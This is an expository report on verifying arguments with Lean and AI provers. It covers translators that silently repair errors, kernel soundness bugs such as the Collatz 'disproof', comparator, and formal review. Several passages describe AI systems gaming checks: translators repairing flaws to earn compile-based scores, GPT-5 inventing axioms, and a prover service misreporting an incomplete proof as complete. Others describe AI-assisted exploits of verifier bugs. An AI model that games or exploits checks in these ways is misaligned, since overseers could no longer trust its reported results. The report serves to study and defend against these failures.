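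Gui and colleagues also reworded correct proofs without changing their content. No system produced fully correct translations more than 26.4% of the time on either problem set, and the rate varied with the wording. Most of this variation was chance. With ProofBridge on miniF2F, two translations of the same text differed in correctness 18.4% of the time, compared with 20.1% for translations of two different wordings. An argument may therefore fail on one attempt and pass on the next with the same wording.

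### Translating single steps

*FaithformBench* tested a narrower task, in which translators turned single steps into Lean statements without having to prove them. The benchmark has 12,784 steps from error-free solutions, each paired with a version that a language model altered to make it invalid. A prover then tried to prove or refute each translation. If it proved the translation of an invalid step, the translator must have repaired the step.

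One example step has the premise 3ˣ = 5. Changing one number in the step from 45 to 51 made it invalid. The Kimina translator correctly treated x as a real number in the original step but declared it a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so any conclusion followed from that premise.

Among the four specialised translators, Goedel was the best at translating valid steps, but it also repaired more invalid steps than the others on three of the four problem sets. The four general models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, made fewer repairs than the specialised ones. In the results of Gui and colleagues, by contrast, Gemini restored nearly every edited line that could be identified. The results probably differ because a single step has no surrounding proof to agree with, and because a translator that doesn't have to prove the step has less need to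 make it true.

### Mistakes that students made

Artificial edits may differ from real mistakes. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) studied 137 proofs by 23 students on an advanced linear algebra course. Their system translates each step into Lean, tries to prove it and explains the result in English. Experts compared the steps with their translations and judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (1.7%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). It was therefore about eleven times as likely to misrepresent an incorrect step as a correct one.

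This is still far better than the results for planted mistakes. LeanSide instructs its translator to preserve errors, and it writes down each claim before trying to prove it. Only one incorrect step passed despite a faithful translation, because the system misclassified it as a repetition of a known fact and so never checked it.

These numbers limit how misleading an acceptance could be. The system accepted at least 94% of the correct steps. Even if it had accepted all 22 unfaithful translations of incorrect steps, it would have accepted only 20% of the incorrect ones. An acceptance would then multiply the odds that a step is correct by almost 5. However, the students weren't trying to deceive the system, and an adversary could look for mistakes that it tends to repair.

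### Why error messages lead to repairs

Twelve of the unfaithful translations had the same cause. The student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose (which swaps the rows and columns of a matrix), and Lean could not express the resulting claim. For example, if A has three rows and two columns, the product AᵀA exists but AA does not, so Lean rejects any statement containing AA before anyone tries to prove it. LeanSide's translator had been instructed to preserve errors, but it kept revising the statement until it compiled, and the easiest way to make it compile was to put the transpose back.

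The claim that 2x = 16 is different, because Lean can express it but nobody can prove it from 2x + 3 = 17. Here failed proofs are what encourage a translator to repair the error. If a system may revise its translation whenever a proof fails, it can keep revising until it has replaced 16 with 14. Locking the wording of each claim before the prover starts prevents this, although a translator may still repair the error beforehand, as DeepSeek-R1 did in the experiments on formalization gaming.

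Fixing the wording doesn't help with the missing transpose, because no valid Lean statement expresses the claim as written. The translator needs to be able to report that the claim makes no sense. That is useful information about the argument, but a system that treats every compiler error as its own mistake will discard it.

The way researchers evaluate translators adds to the problem. According to *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), earlier work scored a translation by whether it compiled or whether a later proof succeeded. When an argument is flawed, a faithful translation often can't be proved and sometimes doesn't compile, so a translator can raise its score by repairing flaws. *FaithformBench* suggests training translators on invalid arguments too, so that they learn to preserve the errors.

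### When a silent repair matters

If the conclusion is true and is all the reasoner needs from the argument, a silent repair does no harm. If the question is whether x = 7, the repaired proof answers it as well as any other, provided that the formal statement is faithful. The reasoner would go wrong only by crediting the author with the proof. After silent repairs, a source that offered ten broken arguments for true claims would appear to have a perfect record, and the reasoner might then trust its eleventh argument on a subject that Lean cannot check.

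If Lean is sound, no repair to the proof can establish a conclusion that is false or doesn't follow from the premises. The translator has to fail or change the claim, for example by adding the assumption that a − b ≠ 0 to the proof that 1 = 2. So if the reasoner has a faithful statement that nobody can alter, repairs to the proof can't lead the reasoner to a false conclusion. For a reasoner who cares only about the conclusion, a correct translation of the statement therefore matters much more than a correct translation of the proof.

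Silent repairs are most dangerous when someone will reuse a flawed step elsewhere. Lean will confirm that 16/64 = 1/4, but a reasoner who takes this as approval for cancelling the sixes will also conclude that 26/64 = 2/4. The same can happen with a lemma in a research paper. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later reported errors. One author corrected a lemma and noted that the main results were unchanged. If a translator had silently fixed that lemma, Lean could have correctly accepted the main results, but anyone who took the lemma from the original text would have copied the mistake. Another author found that the proof of a lemma was wrong and no longer knew whether the main result was true.

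A reasoner can avoid this by reusing only the formal statements that Lean accepted, not the sentences they came from. This is difficult for a system that reads and remembers arguments in prose.

### Following the original step by step

ProofFlow tries to stop the prover from taking shortcuts. It works in three stages:

1. A language model splits the proof into steps and records which earlier steps each one depends on.
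2. A second model turns each step into a separate lemma, whose only premises are the ones that the original used.
3. A prover tries to prove each lemma. If it fails, it tries to prove the opposite, and success there suggests an error in the original.

In the algebra example, the last step would become a lemma that assumes only 2x = 16 and concludes that x = 7. Lean could no longer use the original equation, and the prover could refute the lemma with x = 8.

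Cabral and colleagues tested this on 184 undergraduate theorems with proofs. They scored each step from 0 to 1 for how well the translation matched it, and gave a step 0 if its Lean code failed or used the wrong premises. ProofFlow averaged 0.545, or 0.417 without the restriction on premises. Translating the whole proof at once scored 0.123, and an older step-by-step method scored 0.072.

Part of ProofFlow's lead comes from how the score is defined, because the restricted version automatically meets the requirement to use the right premises. But the restriction also raised the share of steps with working Lean proofs from 68.1% to 74.2%. Only 37.5% of the proofs worked from beginning to end.

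A translation can get the dependencies right and still change what a step says. When Gui and colleagues tested ProofFlow, it kept only about a quarter of the identifiable edits to numbers and symbols that had been planted in proofs, although they ran it with different component models. One reason may be that a language model rewrites every step in self-contained form before the translation into Lean, and could correct the step in the process.

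### Checking each translation before using it

*FaithSieve* describes a system that breaks a proof into even smaller inferences and uses Lean only on the suspicious ones. Before it uses a Lean result, a language model compares the formal statement with the original inference and gives three scores between 0 and 1: one for the premises, one for the conclusion and one for the overall meaning. The system combines them as follows:

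faithfulness = √(premises × conclusion) × overall meaning

A translation that keeps every premise but replaces the conclusion scores 0, whereas a simple average could give it a passing score. If the translation is faithful enough, the system tries to prove or refute the inference. If it runs out of time, it treats the result as inconclusive.

The test used 350 olympiad-style proofs. For each, the system had to find the first wrong step or recognise that the proof was correct. All the versions below used GPT-5.4.

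| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full system | 81.4% |
| Small inferences, but no formal checking | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 reading the proof directly | 72.3% |
| Formal checking with a weaker faithfulness test | 70.9% |
| No division into small inferences | 60.9% |

Formal checking helped only with the stricter faithfulness test. With the weaker test, the system did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 did by just reading the proofs, though only by five proofs. On 200 university-level proofs, the full system scored 84.5% and GPT-5.4 alone 75.0%. GPT-4o, a much older model, wrote all of these proofs, so current models' mistakes may be harder to find. A language model also decides whether each translation is faithful, so the final answer is less certain than a Lean check of a theorem.

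Working step by step has some benefit even without Lean. Barkallah and colleagues had a model rewrite proofs as blocks in ordinary language, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof, and then check each block separately. They tested this on 16 research-level proofs in which referees had found 24 errors. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors with this method and 54% without it, a difference of about three errors. The share of its objections that matched a referee's was about the same (77% and 76%). Because the blocks don't have to compile, the model has less reason to repair a flawed step, but there is also no kernel to catch the errors it misses.

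### Showing the translation to the author

LeanSide shows students an English version of each Lean statement beside the step they wrote. The model that writes the English is given only the Lean code and any error message. If it were also given the student's proof, it might repeat what the student wrote and hide a mistranslation.

Guo and colleagues report that the students were good at spotting these, agreeing with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps. In 11 rounds of revision, students discovered their own mistake because the version Lean verified differed from what they had written. A repair can therefore be useful if the reader notices it. In three cases they did not notice, usually because the system had marked the step as correct and they were concentrating on the steps with errors. So people are least likely to inspect the unfaithful translations that Lean accepts, which are the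 dangerous ones.

An AI system that reads somebody else's argument is in a weaker position than one that wrote the argument, because it can't compare the translation with the intended meaning. An adversary has no reason to point out that the Lean version is better than the original. But the system could borrow a method from the benchmarks by planting a small error in a copy of the argument and translating both versions. If Lean accepts both, the translator is probably repairing mistakes, and Lean's acceptance of the original is weak evidence that its steps are valid. None of these studies tested this as a safeguard for individual arguments.

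## Whether the checker itself can be fooled

The kernel is a program and can have bugs, though everything so far has assumed that it makes no mistakes. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid proof about a famous conjecture, and so did a second checker meant to catch such mistakes. Programmers use the term "soundness bug" for an error that lets a proof checker accept a proof of something false.

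### What a user has to trust

A reasoner who relies on an accepted theorem is trusting several things besides the kernel:

- the logic, meaning the rules of inference and the standard axioms;
- any further axioms that the proof uses;
- the program that compares the theorem somebody proved with the theorem the reasoner asked for;
- the machine, including the compiler that built the kernel, the software that manages its memory, and the processor.

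Lean's logic is the least of these worries. Werner and Carneiro showed that it is consistent if and only if standard set theory stays consistent when infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" are added. These are infinite sizes so large that standard set theory can't prove they exist. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) went further, proving that a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean if and only if it has one in that extended set theory. Mathematicians have worked with such cardinals for decades without finding a contradiction.

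How carefully the rest needs checking depends on who wrote the proof. Lean's reference manual separates honest attempts, which may contain any number of mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead. It counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. This matters because a Lean file can contain programs, which Lean runs while processing the file. Mathematicians use such programs to add proof instructions like `linarith`. But a hostile program can interfere with Lean itself, or pass the kernel a definition that Lean would have rejected if somebody had written it in the ordinary way.

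### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has found an exception.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and it passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), traced this to two unrelated bugs that the disproof exploited together. Lean's kernel skipped a check on certain data types whose definitions refer to themselves. Nanoda made that check, but the week-old version that accepted the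 disproof failed to verify a name in another kind of expression.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that should be impossible to prove, and reported the bug on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. Nanoda's bug was already gone by then, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. A third checker, lean4lean, had copied the official kernel's treatment of these data types and had the same bug. Kumar thinks the kernel and nanoda bugs came to light within days of each other by coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

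None of this shows whether the Collatz conjecture is true. Many readers would have doubted the disproof simply because it claimed to settle such a famous problem, but such doubt is less useful than it used to be. In November 2026, Alpöge published a correct AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an even more famous problem.

### What deliberate searches found

In March 2026, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq, three in unofficial Lean checkers and none in Lean's official kernel. Experts had given the model more precise hints about where to look in Rocq, so the difference doesn't show that Lean's kernel was safer. The results also did not predict well what stronger models would find a few months later.

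The Lean Language Reference, in *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)*, lists fixes for five definite soundness bugs. One was the Collatz bug. Patrick Hulin had found another with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the other three with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, and nanoda caught all three. Exporting the finished proof and checking it in a separate process made three of the five bugs harmless, but not the Collatz bug or one of Selsam's.

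Selsam then used OpenAI's internal models to find three more ways to prove `False`. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* and *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* describe these and a fault in a library Lean uses for arithmetic with large numbers. The table lists them with the Collatz bug and a later fault in compiled code.

| Part at fault | What went wrong | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
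| Kernel (Collatz) | It skipped a check on some data types | Current nanoda |
| Kernel | Some comparisons gave different answers depending on earlier ones | Nanoda |
| Kernel | It answered "no" where it should have reported an error | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda at the time |
| Memory management | A counter overflowed and corrupted data | Kernels that don't run on Lean's own runtime |
| Arithmetic library | Old versions gave wrong results in rare cases | Kernels that don't use that library |
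| Compiled code | A text function didn't match its logical definition | The list of axioms |

The security company Trail of Bits found the last of these while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new code review method. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of Lean that appear to prove the theorem, with Lean's check marks. The proof relied on compiled code, which added an entry to its list of axioms, but the kernel was not at fault. Lean's developers fixed the underlying memory error in about three hours and the remaining mismatch within five days.

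The three faults that Selsam found in this second round and the Collatz bug all required deliberately constructed input. An honest mistake in a proof, like a student's missing transpose, would be very unlikely to trigger any of them. It is less clear whether an AI system would look for such a fault on its own. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless asked to. Two specialists have publicly bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated Lean proof will pass the recommended checks and survive at least 48 hours of expert scrutiny.

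### Comparing the proof with the request

For any proof that might be malicious, the manual recommends a program called comparator. The user supplies a trusted file containing the theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof. The other party supplies a file that is supposed to contain the same theorem with a real proof. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the program then works as follows:

1. It builds each file in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what any program in the file can do.
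2. It exports the finished definitions and proofs.
3. It checks that the theorem, and every definition the theorem depends on, is the same in both files.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel, and through nanoda too if the user has turned that option on.

The third step catches a proof of an easier theorem with the same name, or a proof that changes what a word in the theorem means. The fourth would have rejected the supposed proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the axioms that GPT-5 invented in the experiments on formalization gaming.

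Comparator does not protect against a bug in the kernel. The Lean Language Reference, in *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, warns that the Collatz bug worked even against people who used comparator. With nanoda turned on, comparator's guarantee requires only one of the two kernels to be correct, but both were incorrect for anyone using the older version of nanoda.

The guarantee is also weaker when the request leaves something for the other party to fill in. Suppose a user wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and asks for a statement X, with a proof that the hypothesis is true if and only if X is. The user expects X to be "true" or "false", but the other party can choose the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator accepts this, so its documentation requires a further check, by a person or another program, for any request with such a gap.

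Nor can comparator detect a mistranslation in the trusted file.

### Adding more kernels

A second kernel is useful to the extent that its bugs differ from those of the first. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of knowing an unfixed bug in any given kernel. If the chances are independent, the attacker knows a bug in each of three kernels about once in 8,000 cases, and still has to combine the bugs in a single proof. The 5% is invented, and independence is too generous an assumption. Lean4lean inherited the Collatz bug because its author had copied part of the official design, and nanoda shared one of the bugs that Selsam found later. The chances are also linked because a model that is good at finding bugs in one kernel will be good at finding them in others.

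Even so, none of the kernel bugs in the table is known to have fooled current versions of Lean's kernel, nanoda and lean4lean together. This depends on the versions being current. In the Collatz case, a user who had installed nanoda a week too early would have seen two checkers accept the proof, and might reasonably have felt more confident in it as a result.

Running several kernels has become easier. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the October 2026 release of Lean includes four kernels besides the official one, and that a single command can recheck a project with all of them. The same command runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, whereas the ordinary version might give a wrong answer. Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public collection that tests them on the same proofs.

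The main practical limit is size. Mathlib has about 2.5 million lines, Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million, and one recent project has over 50 million. De Moura says that the current way of exporting proofs to other kernels doesn't work at that scale. Very large AI-written proofs, which no person could read through, are therefore the hardest to check with a second kernel.

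### Proving that a kernel is correct

Checking a proof with more than one kernel makes it harder for a bug in one of them to let an invalid proof through. Proving properties of the kernel can also rule out whole classes of bugs. Candle, for example, is a verified version of HOL Light, a proof assistant with a simpler logic than Lean's. Candle checks HOL Light proofs, so it can't be used to recheck a Lean proof.

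For Lean, Carneiro is still extending the partial correctness proof of lean4lean. In July it didn't yet cover self-referring data types, where the Collatz bug was. De Moura argues that anyone trying to finish that part of the proof would have found the bug, because it made the proof impossible to complete. In October he expected the work to take a few more months.

Another verified kernel, con-leche, arrived sooner. Claude models wrote this Lean kernel and proved it consistent under Breitner's close supervision. Their proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a collection of sets in which all the accepted statements are true. `False` isn't true in any model, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it if the set theory is consistent and the program runs as written. When the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, the Lean community used con-leche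 to check it.

The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in that kernel would matter only if the proof made use of it. The known bugs need deliberate construction to trigger, so an honest proof is unlikely to do so by accident. A more realistic danger is a fault in the compiler or runtime that turns con-leche's source code into a working program. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler fault would now have to affect both languages in the same way to go unnoticed.

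A verified checker can be fast. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

### Keeping the kernel small

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, thinks that Lean's designers made soundness bugs more likely by building self-referring data types into the kernel as basic rules. Isabelle and the HOL family of proof assistants construct such types outside the kernel, from a few simple principles. The construction is tedious, but a mistake in it can only make a proof fail, whereas a mistake in Lean's rules can make the kernel accept a false theorem. Paulson notes that several of Rocq's soundness bugs also came from complex kernel features, in that case recursive functions defined by cases.

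He is equally doubtful about storing complete proofs so that other programs can check them. Writing two days after the Collatz report, he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and nanoda had just missed such an error. He compares the stored proofs to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere, only to find that it won't start when the first car breaks down. If soundness is the main concern, he recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle. He also admits that Isabelle, which he helped to create, has had soundness bugs.

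De Moura draws the opposite lesson from the same case. The disproof was accepted only because two programs each had a different bug, so he thinks independent checking still works as long as users keep both programs up to date. Stored proofs make independent checking possible.

The later bugs support each of them in part. Nanoda rejected most of the invalid proofs that Selsam's searches produced, which is the kind of evidence Paulson found missing in July. However, people found these bugs by looking for them, not because nanoda had flagged a problem. On the other hand, several of the fixes concern the data types that Paulson would have kept out of the kernel, and a complicated rule is easy to get wrong in every kernel that implements it.

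The two remedies are compatible, and Lean's developers are now pursuing both. They are revising the logic to make checkers easier to write, and Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels. An AI system checking an argument today may have little choice of proof assistant. If the argument depends on definitions and theorems that exist only in Mathlib, moving to HOL Light would mean formalizing them again, which could introduce new translation errors.

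### Kernel bugs and judges' mistakes

GPT-5.5, judging without a checker, accepted about a quarter of the invalid proofs in the university mathematics test. There is no comparable percentage for a kernel, because its error rate depends on whether somebody is trying to exploit it. It almost never accepts an invalid proof from somebody who isn't, but an attacker who knows an unfixed soundness bug can almost always get it to accept an invalid proof of any statement they choose.

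A kernel protects very well against honest mistakes and most dishonest arguments, but it fails completely against the rare attack that exploits a bug in the kernel itself. Finding a new bug takes much more skill than writing a persuasive paragraph, though strong models have made it easier. For now, an attacker would usually do better to target the translation of the claim into formal language.

The first large collections of AI-written mathematics don't yet provide much evidence either way. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Three papers picked at random from the collection would all lack Lean code about one time in six, so this could be chance. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-generated Lean code needs several tests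 before anyone relies on it, and that nobody has yet run them systematically on this collection.

Kernel bugs are also much easier to repair than a judge's mistakes. Once somebody has isolated a bug, programmers can correct the faulty lines, often within hours, and the same trick stops working for everyone who installs the new version. Retraining a judge may reduce a weakness without removing it. After a kernel fix, a program can recheck every stored proof and list the theorems that no longer pass. An AI system can benefit from rechecking only if it keeps the formal proof and a record of which checkers accepted it. If it remembers only that Lean accepted the theorem, it will still hold a belief it formed between 25 and 28 July after the bug is fixed.

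## What AI provers can check, and what a failed proof means

A kernel can check only a complete formal proof, and an ordinary argument leaves out steps that a reader can fill in but Lean requires. An AI prover is a program that searches for these missing steps. If it succeeds, the kernel checks the resulting proof. If it fails, the kernel has no complete proof to check, and the reasoner has to decide what the failure means, which depends largely on how good the prover is.

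### How an AI prover works

Most current provers work in a loop:

1. A language model receives a formal theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof.
2. The model writes a proof.
3. Lean checks it and returns any errors, including a list of what remains unproved.
4. The model revises the proof and tries again, until Lean accepts it or the budget runs out.

Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, compared this loop with starting afresh on each try. They gave 14 models up to 32 tries per problem. On 50 competition problems, reading Lean's errors raised the share of problems proved by an average of 7.7 percentage points. On 50 problems that came with their own definitions and lemmas, it didn't help on average (−1.4 points), though the effect ranged from +22 points for Claude Opus 4.7 to −24 for Gemini 3 Flash. Klingner and colleagues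 suspect that smaller models lose track of their earlier mistakes as long error messages pile up.

More than half of the errors were misused proof instructions, bad syntax, unfinished proofs or failures to give a real answer. Lean therefore often rejects an attempt because the code is bad, and such a rejection is not evidence against the theorem.

Provers can also learn from the proofs that Lean accepts. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) describes how AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove a very large number of formal statements. It was trained on each proof that Lean accepted, which made similar proofs more likely in future. Training against a model judge can teach a model to write fluent mistakes, but Lean rejects an invalid proof however fluent it is. The prover could still be rewarded for proving a mistranslated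 statement that happens to be easy.

### From olympiad problems to open conjectures

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 olympiad, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days.

For a while, translation also delayed AI proofs of new results. Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, had one copy of GPT-5 write proofs in ordinary language and another criticise them. They reported solving five of the six 2025 olympiad problems and almost a third of 66 open conjectures in number theory. But they warned that nobody should yet take any of the proofs as correct, because formalizing them was taking much longer than expected.

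A year later, this had changed. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and that a Lean version of the proof was ready the next day. In November, a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The conjecture sets a limit, for most random inputs, on how much less data a quantum computer needs to read than an ordinary one. This proof also has a Lean certificate.

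In December, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (roughly, every well-behaved transformation of a space with infinitely many directions) maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. The answer is no. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) that an Anthropic model constructed a counterexample and that proof checkers accepted a formal version.

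*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists other theorems that now have formal proofs, including Fermat's Last Theorem and a result about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Hales led the 11-year formalization of the Kepler conjecture.

The time and computing power behind such results vary widely. OpenAI's models took an average of three hours for each of the 722 papers it released in October, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that OpenAI's own Navier–Stokes result used 10,000 AI agents. The formal proofs can also be very long. Pagel notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of four pages of prose and 17 million lines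 of Lean.

### Scores, time and cost

Proving arguments at the level of a university course is now quick and cheap. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) tests models on 100 theorems, mostly graduate-level, from qualifying exams and textbooks. Models get up to 40 turns to search the library, test code and submit a proof. These are some results from 29 October 2026, with costs and times averaged over all problems.

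| Prover | Theorems proved | Cost per theorem | Time per theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | $0.56 | 5 min 48 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | $0.96 | 5 min 51 s |
| AlephProver | 100% | $9.35 | 18 min 28 s |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | $0.23 | 4 min 45 s |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 91% | $0.47 | 8 min 16 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | $1.44 | 8 min 40 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26% | $0.78 | 14 min 49 s |

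AlephProver is a specialised system that ran outside the 40-turn limit, so its cost and time aren't strictly comparable with the others.

Human experts wrote and reviewed the formal statements, so the scores measure how well the models prove statements, not how well they translate them into formal language. The scores also don't measure how well the models refute false statements, since every theorem in the set is provable. A prover's strength depends on the subject. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 92% of the competition problems that Klingner and colleagues gave it when it could read Lean's errors and try 32 times.

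Lean's own leaderboard, lean-eval, is harder. Its problems are mostly theorems that people have already proved on paper but that need serious work to formalize, and its organisers hoped that most would be out of reach of public models at launch. Anyone can submit a solution, and a program called comparator checks it, guarding against altered theorems and extra axioms. In an early version of the ranking, ByteDance's Seed Prover was first with 45 solved problems. Lean now lists Axiom Prover first with 264, including the theorem that crystals in three dimensions have exactly 230 kinds of symmetry, and the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which people first proved in 2025. Some of the rise may come from problems added to the list. The ranking counts solved problems and gives no failure rate, which a reasoner would need to interpret a failed search.

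### What the Yang–Mills committee examined

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and "exists" means that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed the proof before its release.

In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and the problem statement in Lean matched the standard ones, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one. They didn't spend their time looking for an invalid step. In a statement on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues explained that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question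 is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

The formal statement OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. These tests resemble the consequence probes that Mohammad and Sheikh used on textbook theorems, except that here the experts knew which properties a Yang–Mills theory must have. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction rests on, an omission no proof checker could have detected.

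Xena counted 290 theorems in OpenAI's October papers that came with Lean code and found that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. A reasoner that accepted such a paper because its Lean code compiles would believe claims that Lean hadn't checked.

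A successful proof is sometimes evidence that the formal statement is correct. Axiom's formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports meeting nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them, and considers the existence of a proof by far the best evidence that they are correct. A mistake in the definition of one of the groups would probably make the theorem false, and Lean would then accept no proof. This reasoning fails for mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove, like the one in the first Yang–Mills statement.

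### What a failed search can mean

If a prover runs for an hour on a translated argument and finds no proof, the conclusion may not follow from the premises, but the failure could also have several other causes.

The budget may have been too small. AlephProver failed four times to prove one *ProofBench* theorem with a limit of $75. When Vals AI raised the limit to $500, it found a proof in 69 minutes for $113. Nothing about the theorem had changed. (After the first complete run, the AlephProver service reported that it had proved all 100 theorems, but the proof of this one had a hole in it, which is a good reason to recheck what a prover reports.)

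A proof attempt may also fail because the prover manages its work badly. Nearly all the proofs DeepSeek V4 submits are correct, but it scored only 16% because it usually ran out of turns before submitting anything. Other models spent long stretches searching the library for a theorem that doesn't exist.

Even a complete proof can be too large for some computers to check. When Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

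A bad translation can make a true claim unprovable. Buzzard's example is a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false and even the best prover could not prove it.

Finally, the claim may be undecidable, which means that the axioms are too weak to prove or refute it. The standard example is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Lean's three standard axioms don't settle it, assuming they are consistent. Any supposed derivation of the hypothesis from them must therefore be invalid, but a prover would search forever for a refutation of the hypothesis, just as it would for a proof.

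Better engineering can't remove this asymmetry entirely. Given unlimited time, a program could list every possible Lean proof in order of length and check each one. It would eventually find a proof of any statement that has one. Otherwise it would run forever, and an observer could never tell whether a proof was impossible or just longer than those checked so far. As Le Duc and Liberti note, this limit goes back to Alan Turing's work on the decision problem. Running a second search for a proof of the statement's negation helps if such a proof exists, but neither search ends if the statement is undecidable.

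### Refuting an argument

A refutation is much more informative than a failed search. When Lean rejected the step from line 4 to line 5 of the proof that 1 = 2, it reported only that the proof lacked something, namely a reason why a − b is not zero. The following theorem establishes that no proof of that step can exist, provided that Lean is consistent:

```
theorem line5_fails :
    ¬ ∀ a b : ℝ, a = b →
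      b * (a - b) = (a + b) * (a - b) →
      b = a + b := by
  intro h
  have h1 := h 1 1 rfl (by norm_num)
  norm_num at h1
```

The sign `¬` means "not". The proof assumes that the step works for all numbers, applies it to a = b = 1, and gets 1 = 1 + 1, which `norm_num` proves false.

Showing that an argument is invalid takes only one case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false, not a proof that the premises make the conclusion false. In the earlier card puzzle, for instance, the premises don't establish whether Mary has an ace. A system that tries to prove that she has one, and then that she doesn't, will fail both times and can't tell from those failures whether the argument is invalid or the prover is too weak. To show that the argument is invalid, it needs a counterexample, such as a case where Sally has a king, John has a queen, somebody else has a jack, and Mary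 has no ace. A program can search for counterexamples directly when there are only finitely many possible cases.

Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) describes a real refutation. Buzzard wanted a theory of finite flat group schemes, a kind of algebraic object, formalized in Lean. He gave classic papers on the subject to Claude Fable and ChatGPT and had them write an exposition in ordinary language. He then passed the document to Logos, a company developing a formalization tool. The next day, Logos reported that one of the claims was false and gave an explicit counterexample.

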